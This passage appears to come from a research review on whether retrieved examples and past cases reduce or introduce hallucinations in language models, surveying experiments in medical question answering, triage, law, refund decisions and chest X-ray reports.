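| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 76.9 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.1 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.7 | 88.6 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.4 | 93.1 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 93.4 |

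Retrieved examples alone did not help. Scores fell in 13 of the 15 comparisons, though often by less than a point, and the two gains were also under a point. This is probably because the answer to each question was in that patient's own notes. Another patient's record can show how precise an answer should be, but not how doctors treated this patient's fracture. In Bodner's bank messages, by contrast, the category of a similar message was usually the right answer.

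Self-critique raised the scores of four models. Liao and colleagues did not test self-critique without the retrieved answer as an example, so their experiment doesn't measure how much the example contributed. Self-critique probably accounts for most of the gain, since the same kind of example had almost no effect on its own.

### How large the gain was

The published gains differ somewhat from those in the table because Liao and colleagues corrected for mistakes by the judge, GPT-4o. Three medical students had marked 100 of BioMistral's answers, and GPT-4o's verdict matched their majority verdict on 94. GPT-4o marked 83 of the 87 correct answers and 2 of the 13 wrong ones as correct. Such mistakes shrink measured differences, as in the experiment by Mulakkayala and colleagues. At these error rates, the correction makes every difference between two methods a quarter larger. The correction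 assumes that GPT-4o makes mistakes at the same rates when it judges the other models. The rate at which it marks wrong answers as correct is estimated from only 13 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 45%.

| Gain from self-critique and an example (points) | Published, corrected | Same correction applied to the scores above |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | +2.3 | −3.7 |
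| DeepSeek-R1 8B | +9.0 | +6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.2 | +4.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | +1.7 | +1.2 |

The two columns should match but don't. Liao and colleagues describe the published figures as the best results for each model, but that can't explain the mismatch for Qwen2.5, whose published gain is the smaller of its two. Four models improve in both columns, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The published gains are statistically significant for DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen2.5.

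The gains are modest even at face value. DeepSeek's error rate fell by about two-fifths, from 23.1% to 14.1%, and Llama's fell from 7.9% to 5.9%. The method also took roughly two to four times as long per question.

BioMistral, the weakest model, still answered about half the questions wrong. Long discharge notes nearly filled its context of about 4,000 tokens, leaving little room for instructions or an example. When asked to find its own mistakes, it often produced unrelated medical text. Newer models accept much longer prompts, so lack of space is mainly a problem for small or old models that hospitals run on their own computers.

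### Examples of answering and of declining

If every example in a prompt ends with a definite answer, the model may respond as if every question has one. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) gave a small model 16 examples of complete descriptions, each with the correct compass direction. The model then made up directions for descriptions that lacked the necessary information, and scored 0.21% on them.

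Examples that are too hard might have a similar effect. Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023), in *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, suspected that showing a model correct answers to questions it couldn't answer itself would encourage it to invent plausible answers. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 2 scored 62.7% with six examples it had gotten wrong, 68.6% with six it had gotten right, and 71.0% with three of each. On school mathematics, the mixture was again best, but hard examples did slightly better than easy ones. The researchers measured only accuracy, so the link to hallucination is still a guess.

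An obvious remedy is to include examples in which the model declines to answer. Direct tests of this on recent models seem to be very rare. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from questions with missing information. One asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call but gives only the rate after the sixteenth minute. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, often identified the missing information while working through a question, but then made up a number anyway.

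| Qwen3-4B (%) | Declines unanswerable questions | Solves answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 47.0 | 90.6 |
| Two-sentence instruction to decline if the question is unanswerable | 74.8 | 90.3 |
| Brief training on the payphone question, no instruction | 86.1 | 87.1 |

When Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the payphone question and repeated the training, the model declined only 45.8% of the unanswerable questions, so the gap in the question was essential. But the training changed the model's parameters and used the model's own behavior under the instruction as its guide, so it does not show that a written example of declining would work in a prompt.

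Such an example would also have to do better than the two-sentence instruction, which achieved about 70% of the gain with almost no loss on the answerable questions. If models copy refusals as readily as other answers, a retrieved refusal could lead them to refuse a similar question they could have answered.

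## Experiments with case-based reasoning systems

Case-based reasoning (CBR) suits problems where the outcome of an old case can serve as a starting point for the new answer. Med-HEAL did not pose that kind of problem, because one patient's record could not show how doctors had treated another. Several research groups have built systems that take a language model through parts of the CBR cycle. Any gain could come from the cases or from the procedure the model follows, and few of the experiments separate the two. Most of them also measure accuracy rather than fabrication.

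### Medical triage with past patients

In 2024, Kaitlynne Wilkerson and David Leake of Indiana University tested whether records of past patients help a model judge how urgently a new patient needs care. They summarize the results and report a follow-up in *Case Hallucinations and Steps Toward Repair* (2025). Each record gives the patient's sex, age, heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, mental state, main complaint and triage score, from 1 (needs treatment immediately) to 5. The archive held 102 patients and the test set 25, so each test patient accounts for 4 percentage points.

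The researchers compared two designs. In one, a conventional program picks the most similar past patient, and the model adapts that patient's score to the new patient. The program adds up the differences between two records, giving some facts more weight than others, and compares the complaints by embedding similarity. In the other design, the model receives a list of past patients and picks the most similar one itself before adapting the score.

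Without any cases, ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 2 70B each gave the recorded score for 7 of the 25 patients (28%). With one case picked by the program, ChatGPT gave it for 15 patients (60%) and Llama 2 for 14 (56%). An improvement this large in both models is unlikely to be pure luck, but its size is very uncertain. ChatGPT's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 14% to 48% without cases and from about 41% to 77% with one.

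Accuracy tended to be lower when the model picked the case. Its choices matched the program's 4–32% of the time, depending on the setup. The model chose from a list of ten patients, so random picks would match about 10% of the time if the list always included the program's choice.

The benefit therefore seems to have come mainly from receiving a well-chosen case. Wilkerson reports in *LLM Reliability and CBR* (2024) that Llama 2 adapted the old scores less often than ChatGPT did. Much of Llama 2's gain may have come from copying the nearest patient's score, which doesn't require a language model. ChatGPT's extra adaptation produced a correct score for at most one more patient in the best condition.

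Wilkerson also notes that the records have been public since 2019, so either model might have seen them in training. That would have raised the scores without cases and made the gain from adding cases look smaller, but there is little sign of this, since those scores were only 28%.

### Cases that the model altered

When Wilkerson and Leake repeated the experiment with Llama 3 70B, the model often changed the facts of the past patients it picked. They had expected better results from the newer model. The table shows how often it changed facts under three sets of instructions: pick the most similar patient, pick the two most similar, or pick the most similar and a contrasting patient (the most similar one with a different triage score).

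| Selected records that the model altered (%) | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient | 0 | 32 | 16 |
| Two patients: most similar | 0 | 32 | 16 |
| Two patients: second most similar | 4 | 68 | 56 |
| With a contrast: most similar | 0 | 32 | 24 |
| With a contrast: contrasting patient | 0 | 44 | 40 |

Maynez and colleagues would call these intrinsic hallucinations, because the model misreported a correct record that was in its context. The model never changed more than two facts in a record, so a reader could easily miss the error. A doctor reading the model's explanation might see a comparison with a patient whose listed heart rate was never measured.

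Llama 3 altered no records when the program picked the case. Wilkerson and Leake suggest that the longer list and the extra task of comparing patients may explain the difference. The model also had to report its choice by writing out the whole record, where it could make copying errors. A system could avoid those errors by asking the model for a patient number and then looking up the record, although the model might still reason from the wrong facts.

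### Correcting the altered cases

Rerunning the same prompt removed at most half of the alterations, so the researchers built a loop to detect and correct them. A program compares the record the model returns with the records on the list. If one matches exactly, the system continues. If most of the facts match one patient, the program gives the model's version, the true record and the differences back to the model and prompts it to correct the record. If no patient matches on most facts, the program provides the list again and prompts the model to make a new choice. After three failed attempts, it flags the answer for human review.

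In early tests, Llama 3 often returned the altered record unchanged, although the prompt contained the right values. Adding a sample correction to the prompt helped. The sample described a 55-year-old woman with eye pain twice, once with the wrong heart rate and blood pressure and once with the right ones.

The next table gives the main results, with the model's temperature (which controls how randomly it picks tokens) set to zero. Where the model picked two patients, the table gives the alteration rate for each.

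| Llama 3 (%) | Altered, before loop | Altered, with loop | Accuracy, before loop | Accuracy, with loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patient | 32 | 8 | 40 | 28 |
| Two patients | 32 and 68 | 8 and 12 | 36 | 32 |
| With a contrast | 32 and 44 | 0 and 8 | 36 | 32 |

Across five temperature settings, the loop cut alterations by 70–100%. But accuracy fell in 13 of 15 comparisons, stayed the same in one and rose in one. Wilkerson and Leake suggest that some of the altered records helped the model reach the right triage score by serving as "ghost cases", artificial cases that fill gaps in an archive.

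The evidence for this is weak. The largest drop was 16 points, or four patients, and two of the three drops in the table come from a single patient each. All 15 comparisons used the same 25 people, so they are not 15 independent tests. The sample correction might also have influenced later answers, since the woman in it had a triage score of 4. The experiment does show that fixing a model's account of its sources doesn't necessarily improve its conclusions. But it didn't test Llama 3 without any cases, so it can't show whether picking its own cases helped the model.

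Llama 3 dates from 2024, and current models probably copy short records more reliably. The check is still useful because a program with the original record can detect any alteration without relying on another model's judgment.

### Legal questions

In an early attempt to combine CBR with RAG, Wiratunga, Abeyratne and colleagues (2024), in *CBR-RAG*, built an archive of 2,084 cases about Australian law. Each case has a question, an answer, a supporting passage from a legal document, and the names that occur in the passage. One question is how a 2015 decision clarified what counts as "reasonable grounds" for a search without a warrant. GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers from real documents, so these cases are closer to annotated passages than to records of how someone solved a problem.

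The best version of the system searched on three parts of a case. Similarity to the old question made up 25% of the score, similarity to the supporting passage 40%, and similarity to the names 35%. The system then put the three highest-scoring cases in Mistral 7B's prompt. Each of the 32 test questions required information from two cases in the archive.

The researchers scored each answer by its embedding similarity to a reference answer, with 1 as the maximum. The average was 0.8967 without cases and 0.9141 with three full cases, a statistically significant increase of 1.9%. All twelve versions with retrieved cases scored higher than the version without them.

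This is weak evidence about hallucination. "Parts are covered for 36 months" and "parts are covered for 24 months" would have very similar vectors, even if only one were true. Mistral also wrote the test questions and reference answers, and supplied the vectors for the scoring. Wiratunga and colleagues recommend review by a legal expert as the next step.

The results don't show much benefit from using full cases instead of passages alone either. With three cases, adding the old questions, answers and names to the supporting passages raised the best search method's score from 0.9092 to 0.9141. With one case, it lowered the score from 0.9121 to 0.9074. Most of the small gain from retrieval seems to have come from the passages, as in ordinary RAG.

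*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) provides more direct evidence of fabrication. A law graduate checked every law and precedent that models mentioned in their essays and found that 14.8% of the 2,575 mentions of laws and 66.9% of the 441 mentions of precedents were hallucinations. These totals combine several models and kinds of prompt, so they do not measure the effect of retrieval, but they suggest that a legal AI system could gain most from looking up precedents.

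Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) presented AALawyer in *Mitigating Legal Hallucinations via Symbolic Constraints and Analogical Precedents* at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The system retrieves statutes and precedents differently. The articles of a statute form a closed set, so AALawyer can tie its search for them to the model's prediction of which article applies. Precedents have no such fixed list, so it searches a large collection of criminal cases for analogous ones, which complement the articles.

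Huang and colleagues report that AALawyer reduces hallucinations. They tested it on an existing legal benchmark and a new one for hallucination risk, and also ran tests with parts of the system removed. They created both the system and the new benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing.

### Reusing a model's own answers

An archive can also consist of a model's own earlier work. In *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse* (2026), Yin and Leake tested PRIM, a system that starts with an empty archive. After each question, PRIM gives the model feedback only on whether its answer was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model explains what might have gone wrong. PRIM then stores the question, answer, feedback and any explanation, and retrieves the most similar stored case for each new question.

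Yin and Leake used 1,985 multiple-choice questions from high school history, science and mathematics. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with answering without stored cases.

| Change in accuracy (points) | History | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +1.7 | −2.6 | +0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | +2.9 | +2.3 | +4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.2 | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +1.4 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
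| Qwen2.5 32B | +1.6 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| Phi-4 | +0.7 | −0.5 | +12.1 |

The average gain was 1.9 points, and four of the 18 changes were statistically significant. Phi-4's increase in mathematics, from 78.8% to 90.9%, accounts for about a third of the total gain. It is so much larger than the others that the stored answers may have corrected the format of the model's replies rather than its mathematics.

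In another version, the model could try again after a wrong answer, and PRIM stored only cases that ended in a right answer. Scoring still counted only the first answer to each question. The average gain rose to 3.0 points, but in six of the 18 combinations, accuracy was lower than with a single round of feedback. On history, this version corrected 23 of GPT-4.1 nano's wrong answers and made 12 right ones wrong.

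One example suggests how the stored cases help. GPT-4.1 nano answered a question about a passage from President Andrew Johnson's veto of the Reconstruction Acts. A later question asked which president wrote the same passage. Without the stored case, the model attributed it to Andrew Jackson, writing about the Bank of the United States. With the case, which contained an analysis of the views on authority in the passage, the model correctly named Johnson. Part of the gain in history may therefore come from questions that share a passage, and such questions would be less common in many real archives.

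The feedback in this experiment was always right because it came from the benchmark's answer key. A company's chatbot has no such key, and customers may not know whether an answer was correct. Yin and Leake suggest that stored answers could make later ones more consistent even without feedback, but they tested only accuracy. Such a system could also repeat its mistakes.

Feedback is more dependable in programming, because a computer can run the code. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (Stocker, 2026) describes an earlier system, DS-Agent, that stores working programs as cases. Reusing these cases raised weaker models' first-attempt success rate by an average of 36%.

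Stocker's own experiment switched case retrieval on and off in an agent built on Gemma 4 31B, with four runs per setting. On one data science competition, average accuracy rose from 80.98% to 81.47% with retrieval. On the other, the agent improved more without retrieval. Even feedback from running code did not produce a consistent benefit in this experiment.

### The same knowledge with different procedures

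In *Can LLMs Reason with Case-Based Structure?* (2026), McConomy, Bond and colleagues at Ulster University isolated the effect of the procedure by giving models the same knowledge every time and varying only how they had to use it. They wrote ten case studies about property companies that use AI and asked models to pick the ten most relevant risks from a library of 87.

Each entry in the library describes a general pattern drawn from research and past incidents. The entry on indirect discrimination applies when a system uses data correlated with a protected trait such as race, its training data reflects past inequality, and nobody has added a fairness constraint. It then describes how these conditions lead to harm. The researchers acknowledge that such patterns are not strictly cases, since they don't record a single problem and its outcome.

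They compared four procedures:

- **Unstructured:** The model ranks the risks however it likes.
- **Step by step:** The prompt asks the model to reason through each risk before ranking.
- **CBR-style:** The model first shortlists 15 risks. For each one, it marks every condition as present, partial or absent and quotes evidence from the case study. It then traces how the harm would come about in this company, and lists what would make it more or less likely.
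- **Deliberation:** The model nominates risks, challenges them in the role of a skeptic, responds to the challenges and writes a final ranking.

With three models and three repetitions, this made 360 runs. The lead author, who has worked in property for over 20 years, recorded the five most relevant risks for each case study before seeing any output. The score is the share of those five that appear among the model's ten picks. Ten random picks would score about 11%.

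| Share of the expert's five risks found (%) | Unstructured | Step by step | CBR-style | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 44 | 45 | 47 |
| Grok | 53 | 57 | 83 | 51 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55 | 47 | No usable output | 48 |

The CBR-style procedure raised Grok's score by 30 points without changing the knowledge supplied. Extra prompting alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since deliberation also used several prompts and did not help. In deliberation, the skeptic removed valid risks because they required inference and had no direct quotation to support them.

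The same procedure had no effect on GPT-4o. In all 30 runs, DeepSeek R1 used so many tokens on reasoning that it reached the output limit before answering. A higher limit might have produced a different result. Two of the three models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may respond differently. Developers can't assume that a CBR-style prompt that works for one model will work for another.

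Grok's gain depends on the judgment of one person, who also helped design the procedure. That person fixed the list of risks in advance and used it for every condition, which leaves less room to favor one condition. There were also only ten case studies, and repeated runs do not add to that number.

In McConomy and colleagues' study, an expert reviewed 100 risks that Grok had selected with the CBR-style procedure, accepting 59, partly accepting 22 and rejecting 19. Quoted evidence should make such mistakes easier to find, because a reader can challenge a single condition instead of the whole assessment. But the study did not specifically test whether the models hallucinated, and someone should still check the quotations against the original, because Llama 3 altered patient records.

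The triage experiments and this one therefore measured different gains. Wilkerson and Leake's models gained about 30 points from receiving one well-chosen case, which was a new source of information. Grok also gained about 30 points, but by making better use of information it already had. The scales and tasks differ too much to compare the two figures directly, and neither experiment tested every combination of cases and procedure on the same model.

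### Judging irrelevant cases relevant

A model that follows the CBR cycle has to recognize when a past case does not apply. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented credit card applications. Each application had up to ten factors, such as a limited credit history or a stable job, and a formal rule determined the right decision.

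Under this rule, a past case is relevant only if the new application has all of that case's factors. The decision starts from a default, such as rejection. A relevant case with the opposite outcome overturns the default, unless a more specific relevant case overrides that case.

Suppose the bank once approved an applicant with a low income, a limited credit history and a stable job. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. The old case is irrelevant because the new applicant has neither a low income nor a stable job on file, so the bank rejects the new application by default. If a model wrongly judges the old case relevant, the decision changes to approval.

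The researchers' system, AAM-CBR, has a language model judge the relevance of each past case and extract its factors. An ordinary program then applies the rule to make the decision. They compared this with putting all the cases in a single prompt and asking the model for a decision. Both methods were tested with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o. Each test had ten past cases, and each score comes from 50 new applications.

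The models were biased toward judging past cases relevant. That bias does the most harm when the new application has few factors, because few past cases are then truly relevant. With *n* of the ten possible factors, the chance that a randomly chosen past case is relevant is

$$2^{\,n-10}$$

which is about 6% for six factors, 25% for eight and 100% for ten. The table gives the results when the default was rejection. Its last column is a rough calculation of what a system would score if it always returned the opposite of the default, assuming that half of the past cases were approvals.

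| Correct decisions (%) | AAM-CBR, Gemini | AAM-CBR, GPT-4o | Single prompt, Gemini | Single prompt, GPT-4o | Always approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 factors | 28 | 24 | 76 | 54 | 27 |
| 8 factors | 70 | 74 | 34 | 46 | 74 |
| 10 factors | 100 | 98 | 0 | 18 | 100 |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that combining a language model with formal rules becomes more important as the number of factors grows. The last column suggests another explanation, because AAM-CBR scored almost exactly what it would have scored by approving everyone. With ten factors, every past case is relevant, so a model that always answers "relevant" makes no mistakes. Near-perfect scores there are therefore not evidence that the model can tell relevant cases from irrelevant ones.

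The single prompt's low scores need careful interpretation. With approval as the default, the prompt got 90% right with Gemini and 80% with GPT-4o on applications with ten factors. The models sometimes weighed favorable factors against unfavorable ones, even when the prompt told them not to. A bank might consider that sensible, but it was wrong under a rule that ignores whether a factor is favorable and was applied to largely random past outcomes.

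Legal argument requires a similar judgment, since a lawyer should not cite a precedent that shares nothing useful with the current dispute. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) asked models to build arguments from supplied cases and checked whether they invented factors that were not in those cases. They also told the models to abstain when the cases supported no argument. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models most need to improve at following such instructions before lawyers can rely on them for this work.

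## Experiments that change what the retrieved cases say

Most experiments on case-based reasoning compared answers with and without cases. That comparison can't show whether a case's facts or its recorded outcome changed an answer. Two studies from late 2026 kept the question the same and changed the cases. One tested decisions on refunds and warranty claims, and the other tested chest X-ray reports.

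### A refund request that could go either way

A guest rents an apartment through Airbnb for five nights, and the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering. The guest reports this with a video on the first day and stays. The host replies that the tank is small and refills in an hour. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences, so a reasonable person could decide either way.

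Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on this request and 64 others like it. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Apple's warranty and the US tax agency's rules for waiving penalties, and wrote 310 requests with help from an AI assistant. They kept the 65 that the model approved in one, two or three of four attempts.

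For each request, the researchers also wrote six near-copies with a few details changed. Three were stronger claims that warranted approval, and three were weaker claims that warranted denial. In the stronger versions of the hot-water example, the host canceled the day before arrival, the apartment had no hot water for the whole winter stay, or it had no running water at all. In the weaker versions, the shower head sprayed slightly to one side, the guests had left the hot tap running for an hour, or they reported the problem three weeks after checkout with no evidence. The model received three of these near-copies as past cases, along with the policy, the new request and an instruction to apply the written criteria.

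| Past cases shown with the hot-water request | Approvals in six attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Weaker claims, recorded as denied | 0 |
| Weaker claims, recorded as approved | 6 |
| Weaker claims, no recorded outcome | 6 |
| Stronger claims, no recorded outcome | 0 |

When the outcomes of the weaker claims changed from denied to approved, the model went from refusing every time to approving every time. The facts also had a surprising effect, as the model called having only ten minutes of hot water a minor inconvenience when it saw that complaint alongside claims about a total lack of water.

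These figures measure how the model was misled in its decisions, not whether it invented facts. The model could reach either decision without making anything up, and Yao and colleagues did not score the accuracy of its stated reasons. But a chatbot that decides wrongly may then tell the customer, as fact, that the policy does not cover the claim.

### Changing only the recorded outcome

Over all 65 requests, DeepSeek approved 51.5% when it saw no past cases. The table shows how often it approved them with three.

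| Approval rate (%) | Stronger claims as cases | Weaker claims as cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as approved | 40.0 | 76.7 |
| No recorded outcome | 34.6 | 58.5 |
| Recorded as denied | 6.4 | 32.1 |

Switching the outcomes from denied to approved raised approval by 33.6 points with the stronger claims and 44.6 with the weaker ones, an average of 39.1. Approval rose under all nine policies.

The effect depended heavily on how closely the cases resembled the request. When the cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, switching their outcomes raised approval by only 6.3 points, which could be due to chance. Earlier research on worked examples with flipped answers also found that models copied most when an example closely resembled the question.

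Yao and colleagues tested two warnings. Telling the model that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria take precedence cut the effect from 39.0 points to 21.8. Telling it not to rely on recorded decisions at all cut the effect to 29.1. The milder warning reduced the effect more, but the margins of error overlap. In a separate test with invented policies, extended reasoning reduced the effect from 55.1 points to 37.5.

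Changing the retrieved cases probably has less effect on clear-cut requests. In Bodner's test with 30% of the stored examples wrong, Jev lost 15.5 points of accuracy on questions where it had been unsure without examples, and 5.3 points where it had been confident. Yao and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern. When they ran each of their 65 requests 34 more times without cases, only 24 still had approval rates between 25% and 75%. The recorded outcomes moved decisions by 35.1 points on those 24 requests and by 41.5 points on the other 41.

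### Results for six other models

Yao and colleagues repeated the test on three Claude models and three GPT models, one small, one medium and one large from each family. They used the original near-copies and a second set that changed only the detail that made the request a close call. In the hot water example, the new copies would change how badly the hot water failed, while the original ones might change who caused the problem or when the guest reported it. Figures in parentheses could be due to chance.

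| Change in approval (points) | Outcomes switched to approved, original set | Outcomes switched to approved, second set | Stronger instead of weaker claims, original set | Stronger instead of weaker claims, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | (−12.1) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middle) | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
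| Claude Opus 5.5 (large) | (−4.4) | (−3.6) | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (middle) | (+3.8) | (+2.3) | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (large) | (−3.1) | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

The smaller models and Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed the recorded outcomes. The researchers detected no such effect in the largest model of either family, and with the second set Sol moved slightly away from the outcomes. But an average near zero can hide shifts in both directions. With the second set, recorded approvals made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20.

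The facts of the cases influenced all six models. With the recorded outcomes removed, the researchers found that approval rates were 13 to 41 points lower when the prompt contained stronger claims than when it contained weaker ones. A company could therefore test whether wrongly recorded outcomes affect a large model, find no effect, and still have an archive that skews the model's decisions.

All the requests were borderline for DeepSeek, but some may have been easy for the other models. Effect sizes also vary so much within a model family that a company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

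### Why stronger past claims made approval less likely

Yao and colleagues propose two explanations. In the first, which they call discriminative inference, the model compares the new request with stronger claims to find what it lacks. The stronger claims describe a guest who had no hot water and left early. This guest had some hot water and stayed, and the model treats those differences as reasons to refuse, even if the policy doesn't require a guest to leave.

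The alternative is a contrast bias, in which stronger claims make a weaker one seem less serious. For example, ten minutes of hot water seems tolerable next to no running water. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) found a similar bias in language models that rated how relevant documents were to a search. The models gave lower ratings to documents that came after highly relevant ones, though the effect varied by topic. The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 2, all old by now.

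The results do not settle which explanation is right. For five of the six Claude and GPT models, the effect was larger when the cases differed from the request only in the decisive detail, which fits discriminative inference. But DeepSeek's approval rate also fell by 16.7 points after it saw stronger claims about a different request. A stricter standard for approval explains that drop more easily, because those claims can't be compared directly with the request.

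The facts and the outcome of a correctly recorded case can influence a model's decision in opposite directions. DeepSeek approved 40.0% of the requests when given stronger claims recorded as approved, and 32.1% when given weaker claims recorded as denied. Both rates are below the 51.5% it approved with no cases. If most of the approved claims in an appliance maker's archive involve severe faults, a chatbot that consults the archive may become too strict with ordinary claims.

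### Correctly recorded cases that led decisions astray

In those tests, the researchers picked the cases. They also built an archive of all 780 near-copies and used a keyword search to retrieve three for each request. For 61 of the 65 requests, all three came from that request's own near-copies. Reversing every stored outcome shifted DeepSeek's approval rate by 24.9 points toward the reversed outcomes. The shift was still 15.6 points after the researchers removed each request's own near-copies, so errors can spread from cases that are only loosely similar.

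The same reversal had no detectable effect on Opus 5.5 or Sol. To test whether the cases helped these models decide correctly, the researchers compared the models' decisions with the judgments of three people who had read only the policies and requests. The three agreed on an approval or denial for 39 requests. Retrieving correctly recorded cases lowered agreement with the human answer by 19.7 percentage points for Opus and 15.4 for Sol, compared with seeing no cases. Without cases, Sol had matched the human answer in 94.9% of its decisions. When the recorded outcomes were reversed, Opus's agreement was 12.0 points higher than with the correct records, but still lower than with no cases.

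The human answers can be disputed, because the policy did not directly decide 35 of the 40 requests the three people judged. But a fall of 15 to 20 points is still large for two models that seemed unaffected by wrong outcomes. The effect of the facts probably explains the fall, since cases that resemble the request but are clearly stronger or weaker push the decision away from their own outcome.

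Retrieved cases can also improve decisions substantially. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), the model Jev had to decide whether posts broke a community's rules and, if so, which rules. Past moderation decisions raised its score for picking the exact outcome by 12.4, 5.2 and 22.2 points in three evaluations. A second model, Laya, benefited much less. Moderators' past decisions may show how a community interprets a vague rule, which the rule's text does not show. Yao and colleagues chose borderline requests and invented the cases surrounding them. They have not yet tested an archive of real claims.

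### Reports from other patients' X-rays

Unlike a refund decision, which has only two possible answers, a written medical report can contain invented findings. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5 write reports on 100 chest X-rays from a hospital collection. LLaVA-1.5 is an older general-purpose model that accepts images as well as text and has no special training in radiology.

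The model wrote a report on each X-ray three times, once from the X-ray alone, once with three reports on similar-looking X-rays from other patients, and once with three deliberately mismatched reports. The search compared image embeddings from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text. An automatic labeler, CheXbert, checked every report for 14 standard categories, such as edema (fluid in the lungs), and the researchers compared the results with the radiologist's report for that patient.

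They scored the findings with clinical F1, which rewards a report for including true findings and penalizes it for adding false ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct findings}}{\text{findings the model reported} + \text{findings the radiologist reported}}$$

A score of 1 means that the two lists match exactly.

| | X-ray alone | With similar reports | With mismatched reports |
|---|---|---|---|
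| Clinical F1 | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.043 |
| Outputs with an unsupported finding | 32% | 80% | 98% |
| Outputs with an unsupported finding that is also in the retrieved reports | 0% | 76% | 98% |

Retrieving similar reports doubled the F1 score but also put a false finding into most of the outputs. To see how both can happen, suppose a group of patients has ten true findings. Without retrieved reports, the model reports two findings, one of them correct, for an F1 of 2 × 1 / (2 + 10) = 0.17. With them, it reports 12 findings, four of them correct, for an F1 of 2 × 4 / (12 + 10) = 0.36. The score more than doubles, but false findings rise from one to eight, so a hospital that looked only at F1 would wrongly conclude that retrieval had made the reports safer.

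The real outputs showed the same mixture. In 55 of the 100 cases, retrieval recovered a true finding the model had missed on its own. But for one patient, the radiologist had found nothing wrong, and neither did the model when it saw only the X-ray. When it was also given a similar report, it added a lung lesion from that report, and with mismatched reports it added six false findings.

### Telling copying from coincidence

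Idoko and colleagues define a retrieval-induced hallucination as a finding that appears in the model's report and in a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's. This definition could overcount, because three full retrieved reports mention many conditions and might happen to include a finding the model made up by itself.

To estimate how often a false finding matches by coincidence, the researchers compared the reports that the model had written from the X-ray alone with the retrieved reports, which it had never seen. A false finding matched in 18% of cases. With the similar reports in the prompt, the rate was 76%, so chance doesn't explain 58 percentage points of it.

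The control probably underestimates coincidental matches somewhat, because the model reported few findings when it worked alone and so had fewer chances to match one. The wording of the outputs is stronger evidence of copying. When the model was given similar reports, 95% of its outputs contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's. None of the outputs written from the X-ray alone did. The longest copied run in each output had a median length of 17 words, and the longest overall was 70 words.

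Some of the copied phrases are true of the new patient, but many described a particular past patient. The model copied a note about the position of a catheter near the heart, a large goiter seen on an earlier scan, and the words "right breast is absent". A doctor reading that last phrase would think the new patient had had an operation that never took place. Here the model reproduced the facts of past patients accurately but attached them to the wrong person, whereas Llama 3 altered such facts in the triage experiments.

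The 100 X-rays came from only 27 patients, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Stronger models might also copy less. The nearest evidence on newer models is mixed. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models whether X-rays from the same collection were normal or abnormal. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both right 83% of the time when they also had the patient's report. When the researchers substituted a report from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, accuracy fell to 18% and 17%. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

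Adding up to five reports on irrelevant earlier examinations, mostly of other body parts, lowered the models' accuracy by only one or two points. So clearly irrelevant reports had little effect on these models' answers, but a report that appeared to describe the same X-ray had a larger one. Relying on that report was partly reasonable, because the prompt presented it as the patient's own. Models might do better if the retrieval system clearly marked reports as belonging to other people, but this experiment did not test that.

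### Why a similarity threshold would not have helped

Of the 100 X-rays, 28 showed no disease, but for 24 of those the search returned at least one report that described an abnormality. Idoko and colleagues attribute this to the embeddings, which mostly reflect the patient's anatomy and how the technician took the picture. A small patch of fluid changes the image much less than a different body shape or camera angle does.

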